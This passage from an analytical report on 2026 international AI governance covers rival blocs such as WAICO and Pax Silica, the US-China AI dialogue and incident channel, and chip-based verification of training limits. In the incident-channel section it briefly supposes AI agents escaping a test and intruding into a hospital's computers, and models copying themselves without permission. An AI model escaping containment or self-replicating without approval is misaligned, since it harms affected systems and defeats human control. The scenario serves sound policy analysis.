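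*Kazakhstan* joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. Kazakhstan also takes part in a commission of political leaders and technology executives that the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch that month. Dealing with both Pax Silica and WAICO has few disadvantages for Kazakhstan while the first is non-binding and the second is not yet operating.

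South-East Asian countries have done this for longer. In 2024 their regional organisation, ASEAN, issued a joint statement on safe AI with the United States, took up China's governance initiative at a summit with Beijing, and agreed with India to cooperate on digital technology. Turbov describes the method as "acknowledgement without endorsement, participation without adoption". Seven ASEAN members have since signed up to WAICO, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines were not among the first thirty-seven signatories.

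The American rule on rented chips from November limits what such diplomacy can achieve. Its licence requirement covers WAICO signatories such as Indonesia, but also Singapore, one of the first signatories of Pax Silica, so membership of either apparently made little difference.

### Building at home and acting together

*India* is trying to build its own AI systems. Its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme in March 2024, and has since gathered more than 38,000 chips that local developers can rent for less than a dollar an hour. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to train a large model for Indian languages, and gave it access to 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips are enough to train a useful model, but they are only about 4 per cent of the number planned for one European gigafactory.

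The chips also come from an American company, so India's independence is limited to its control over data and models. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, which makes sense for a country that wants to build its own AI but can't yet make the hardware. The EU, in a similar position, joined in June while planning gigafactories and writing rules to keep its most sensitive data off foreign clouds.

African governments have tried to act together. According to Turbov, the African Union demanded in a 2022 declaration that Africans set out their own philosophy, policies and accountability rules for AI. By 2024 the Union wanted global governance to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". A position shared by fifty-five governments is harder to ignore than one government's, and Xi offered a cooperation centre to the Union as a whole.

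Thirteen African states signed the WAICO agreement separately. They may have wanted seats on the Council from the start, and they can still vote together there. If they did, they would be the second-largest regional group, after Asia. But their interests differ. Kenya has a busy technology industry and could use WAICO to find customers, while a country with unreliable electricity needs power stations before it needs either rival's AI models.

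Canada wants richer middle powers to do something similar. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that they had to act together or have others decide for them. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Such a group could share computing centres, buy chips in bulk and accept each other's safety tests. But its members also compete with each other, since each wants the data centre, the laboratory and the jobs on its own territory.

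### Weaker rules or better offers

A government with several organisations to choose from could join the one with the weakest requirements. For example, a government that doesn't want citizens to challenge an algorithm's decisions can stay out of the Council of Europe's convention and still point to its WAICO membership as proof that it takes AI governance seriously. According to Magliveras, no country had ratified the convention by August 2026.

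This would do harm only if WAICO replaced stricter rules that its members would otherwise have accepted. Most of them never intended to join the European convention. Georgia is a better test, because it has signed both. If it ratifies the Shanghai agreement but not the convention, that would be some evidence that the easier option is drawing countries away. Governments also can't choose the rules of their export markets, so Serbian companies that sell AI in the EU still have to follow its AI Act.

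A more hopeful reading is that rival organisations have to compete for members by offering them benefits. When a Kenyan engineer gets a training place, a third country gains from the rivalry, which is close to the opposite of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Graylin and colleagues add that WAICO's plans for training and access to computing closely match those of a Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed, so the two could work together. More than twenty countries have offered centres for a related UN training network.

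In the same collection, Graylin concludes that those who see WAICO as a rival to the UN and the West are right about China's intent, and those who see it as complementary are right about its substance. He therefore recommends that Western governments take observer status, help write its evaluation standards and connect its programmes with the UN's. The objection is that this would lend respectability to a body that spreads Chinese standards. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European organisations, considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of those standards by default. Many of WAICO's members have little technical capacity, so it is harder for them to challenge an expert from Beijing on a testing method. Observers with that capacity could help them do so.

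Both readings can be right, because governments may be getting better offers and weaker safety rules at the same time. More than 1,500 organisations and governments submitted views before July's UN dialogue in Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation competing to attract governments is therefore likely to offer courses and computers before inspections. Chatham House argues that the race for supremacy is preventing the emergence of institutions to manage shared risks. Although the new groups are institutions, they are evidence for that argument, because none of them has set limits on dangerous models.

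### Do the forums agree anyway?

The best evidence against fragmentation comes from the Bennett School in Cambridge, where Turbov leads a project on AI and geopolitics. The school's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) compares the aims of international organisations, using 1,041 policy documents from a decade of AI governance. Of these, 714 come from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and the rest come from the G20 and regional organisations such as ASEAN, APEC and the African Union.

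They had expected rival blocs with incompatible priorities, but found that very different organisations wanted much the same things: accountable algorithms, help for workers whose jobs change, data protection, cooperation on security, and AI for health and the climate. The organisations disagreed mainly about methods. Turbov calls this functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can serve the same purpose.

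His main example is transparency:

- APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, relies on officials who review an AI system before anyone uses it and keep the final say over its decisions.
- ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.
- The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture, and not only to engineers.
- The G20 agrees on broad principles and lets each country decide how to apply them.

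Turbov argues that all four let people examine, contest and correct a decision, so governments could recognise each other's rules without making them identical. He also expects this agreement to last because it comes from shared problems, not from a bargain a new president could cancel.

There are reasons to be less confident. ASEAN's guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't guarantee that a person whose loan application was rejected by software will have somewhere to appeal. Policy documents also can't show whether two rules have the same effect on the people subject to them. The documents are a biased sample too, because an organisation usually publishes what its members agreed on, and a proposal that one side blocked may be missing from the collection.

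The organisations also did not reach their positions independently. The United States belongs to the UN, the OECD, NATO, APEC and the G20. In June 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles taken from the OECD, which had agreed on them only weeks before. Some of the convergence is therefore copying. This is still useful evidence that China and Russia could accept principles written by a group of mostly rich democracies, but it means the agreement depends more on politics than Turbov suggests.

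He also credits the G20 with deliberately protecting its work on AI from geopolitical tension. In November 2025, however, President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the G20 summit he was hosting in 2026. Eight months later, South Africa became a founding member of WAICO.

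## What the rivals have agreed on, and why

The United States and China were negotiating with each other while recruiting members for rival organisations. Their agreements on AI are short and none is a treaty, but the presidents of both countries have personally approved them.

### From Lima to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint statement. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently.

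Neither country gave up much in the Lima statement. American policy since 2022 had already required a human "in the loop", both for launching nuclear weapons and for the steps that inform the president's decision. The statement covers only the decision itself, so either country can still let AI analyse radar signals or propose targets. A false alarm from such software could mislead the person who decides. The statement also doesn't define human control or give either country a way to check on the other. Its main value is that China, which seldom discusses how it commands its nuclear forces, put a position on record.

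Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American summary of the visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The omission does not prove that Washington had lost interest, because a promise to talk is harder to present to voters as a victory than an order for 200 Boeing aircraft.

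On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific proposal to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. American officials reportedly also planned to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

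China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That arrangement leaves AI largely to trade and finance officials, who can offer tariff cuts in return for a concession on AI but don't command armed forces or test models.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published the results separately, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the passage on AI.

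| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

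The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The discrepancy probably makes no practical difference, because the Trump administration applies the term to all AI. But a Chinese engineer could reasonably take an "SI incident" to mean an accident with a system far more capable than any that exists. On that reading, the agreement wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot that helped someone attack a power grid.

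Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the full Chinese list of results, lists AI seventh of eight. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the item on AI, since officers would probably hear of a military accident involving AI before trade officials did.

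When a reporter asked whether the bilateral talks would be enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated Beijing's position that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

### An hour in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November exchange to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the leaders' next meeting would advance the new dialogue.

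Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a two-day summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting lasted an hour, and the two leaders also had trade, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but mentions no new agreement on AI. Bessent made a much stronger claim on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that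 involve AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the Lima statement's commitment will extend beyond nuclear weapons to a large part of warfare. How large a part is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The same is true of most of the autonomous weapons that armies are buying.

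BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also describes an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview supports this, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed. That day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

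None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised. But neither government seems to have announced a session, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

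### What the agreements leave out

The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that the AI talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen this subject more consistently than any other. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

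The two governments also accepted no limit on how large a model a company may train, how fast it may develop the next one, or what it must prove before a release. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The closest the two sides have come to addressing how models are developed is a comparison of test methods, which Bessent expects but which has not yet happened.

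Even the incident channel is mostly undefined. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Two months after the summit, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

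If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and entered a Chinese hospital's computers, the company might need days to find out whose computers they were. American officials could raise a false alarm by calling Beijing at once, but if they waited until they were certain, Chinese investigators might already have traced the intrusion and concluded that it was an attack. By calling, the officials would also admit fault and reveal something about what the model can do. The decision would be harder still if the model belonged to an intelligence agency. Without a rule agreed beforehand, officials would have to weigh all this during the emergency, when they have the strongest reasons to stay silent.

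Some commentators have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. The founding memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack.

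In 1971 each country also promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. Each also promised to announce missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The AI channel has no published equivalent of either the 1963 memorandum or the 1971 agreement. But the 1971 agreement came eight years after the memorandum, so a channel that starts without a list of incidents is not necessarily useless.

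Scientists have already drafted something that could become such a list. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Chinese colleague Andrew Yao proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Officials could turn that into a duty to report any model that copied itself to outside computers without permission. Agreeing on self-improvement would be harder, because the leading companies now openly use AI to develop its successors.

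For a channel to work, both sides must also be willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had cancelled several military talks the previous August, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Chinese leaders have tended to treat contact as a reward for good relations, whereas American officials want it most when relations are bad. If that difference persists, the AI channel could go unused in the kind of crisis the two countries created it for.

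### Why rivals can agree at all

Governments in a stag hunt that distrust each other need some other reason to expect restraint, and four conditions can help supply one:

- *A shared danger.* If a country would suffer from its own recklessness, it has a reason to keep a promise even when nobody is watching.
- *A narrow subject.* Rivals can then agree without giving up what they are competing for.
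- *Compliance that each side can check.* Cheating gains less if the other side finds out early enough to respond.
- *Repeated dealings.* A government that expects to need its rival's cooperation next year loses something by breaking its word today.

An agreement does not always need all four. Checking matters little when neither side wants to do what the agreement forbids, and this is largely true of the Lima statement. A government that let software launch its missiles would endanger itself first. But a government that fears a surprise attack might still automate more than it would like. In 1985, for example, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter. It left the final decision to humans, but it could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

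The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a harder case, because both superpowers wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons. But fallout from their tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, so the danger was shared and visible to voters. Negotiators had been meeting since 1958 but had not built much trust. In 1961 the Soviet Union had ended a joint pause in testing with a series of very large explosions.

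The treaty banned only nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had first discussed a ban on all tests. But their instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. Moscow would allow two or three a year, while Washington wanted at least seven. The three governments therefore left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

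The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before, but the later tests were all underground. France and China did not join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. If rival governments follow the same path with AI, they will agree on the dangers they both see and shift their competition to whatever the agreement leaves out.

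Trade rules eventually went much further. In 1934, a year after the failure of the London conference, Congress allowed President Roosevelt to cut American tariffs by up to half in return for cuts by trading partners. By 1940 the United States had made such deals with about twenty countries. In 1947 twenty-three governments used a similar method to create the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

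These governments shared the memory of the 1930s, and they began mainly with tariffs on goods. A broader plan for an International Trade Organization, which would also have covered employment and investment, failed because the US Congress never approved it. Compliance with tariff cuts is easy to check, because an exporter who pays too much at the border complains to its own government. The members had held eight rounds of talks by 1994, and a country could withdraw its own tariff cuts if a partner broke a promise.

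But most of these countries were American allies or hoped for American aid, and the Soviet Union did not join. The agreement is therefore good evidence that governments can escape a cycle of retaliation, but much weaker evidence that military rivals can. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but its membership did not prevent the tariff war of 2025.

Judged by the same four conditions, the AI incident channel should be easier to sustain than a limit on development. An escaped model could hurt both countries, a warning gives away little of what they compete for, and their officials expect to meet again. Checking compliance is the hardest condition to meet, because China would notice an attack on its own hospital but could not know about an accident that an American company had contained and concealed.

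A limit on training frontier models would restrict what the rivals mainly compete over, and punishment might come too late to deter cheating. Such a limit would therefore depend much more on each side's ability to verify the other's compliance.

### Checking what happens inside a data centre

Trained models are easy to copy, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, which come from a small number of factories and are hard to make in secret.

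The simplest idea is a register of every advanced chip and its owner. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If a government had secretly diverted 1 per cent of its registered chips, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time. But this works only for chips on the register, so the two countries would also have to watch each other's chip factories and account for the millions of chips already sold. Years of smuggling have made the second task harder.

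Chips could also report roughly where they are. A chip with suitable software answers a signal from a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a buyer had moved a chip from Malaysia to Beijing, but not what the chip was computing.

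Chinese regulators are already suspicious of such features, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a tracking function or a backdoor. The chip tracking in the American defence bill would serve Washington's export controls, which gives Beijing another reason to reject it. An agreement between the two countries would probably require engineers from both to design the device together, or at least inspect every part of it.

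In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep a partial record of their work so that inspectors could check how they were used. During training, a chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was processing. The developer would separately store the data and settings for each training run. An inspector could later pick a chip, read its log and ask the developer which run the fingerprint came from, then repeat a small part of that run to check whether it produced the same weights. A developer that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have no permitted run that matched the log.

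This would be far cheaper than repeating the whole training run, but it raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman described for arms control in general. The training data and methods that prove compliance are also what a competitor would most like to steal. The two sides could run the check on isolated computers in a building that both guard, and let only a yes-or-no result leave the building. They would then have to trust those computers, which is a similar but smaller problem.

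The method suits a single very large training run better than the way companies now build models. In much of the later training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. An inspector who sees only which chips are busy would find this hard to distinguish from serving customers.

Any limit on computing power would also need regular revision. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer needs only a ninth as much, and could train a system under the limit that once would have exceeded it. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but that would restrict more and more ordinary businesses and give inspectors many more sites to visit.

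An agreement on human control of weapons is even harder to verify. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a human order, and a software update can remove that requirement. Officers could show each other their procedures and training manuals, or keep records that investigators could read after an accident, but these measures would not prove what an army would do in a war.

As a smaller first step, governments could give the same set of tests to their own companies and compare the results, without exchanging any models. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described might lead to this. Shared tests would not prevent cheating, but they would give each government a better idea of which abilities worry the other.

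### First step or cover

Supporters of the talks value the contacts set up through them more than the promises made there. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs but set up working contacts that could stop problems from escalating, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees these contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable" than the two leaders' personal friendship. Fudan University already considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising in May, when the two sides had agreed only to hold talks.

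Sceptics doubt that the talks can address the issues that divide the two countries. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said how important AI is to their global competition. She thinks this makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the trade and investment boards from the May summit as "a management device" that excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls. The AI dialogue has since brought the first of these into the talks, but Greer kept the other two out.

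A harsher view is that the talks let both governments look responsible while they carry on competing. Bessent's remarks give this some support. He called the military agreement a major achievement and, in the same interview, argued for keeping the American lead and restricting China's access to rented chips. He saw no contradiction, since requiring a human to approve a military operation has "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two sides could agree on it.

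The talks would do harm as cover only if they replaced something stronger, and there is little sign that they have. The Trump administration was voting against modest texts on military AI at the UN almost a year before it proposed the incident channel, and Beijing had not offered to limit its own developers. The talks could still do harm later if officials used them to argue that a binding agreement was unnecessary.

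The test ban suggests that both verdicts can be true of the same agreement. It let the arms race continue through underground testing, but it also gave the superpowers a treaty that they kept, five years before they agreed on a wider one to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The AI talks have not yet produced anything that either government could be caught breaking. A published list of incidents, named contact points and a trial message could change that with little effort, and none of them would require either country to slow its AI development.

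The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Many of the same officials handle trade and AI, so a new tariff dispute could interrupt both sets of talks.
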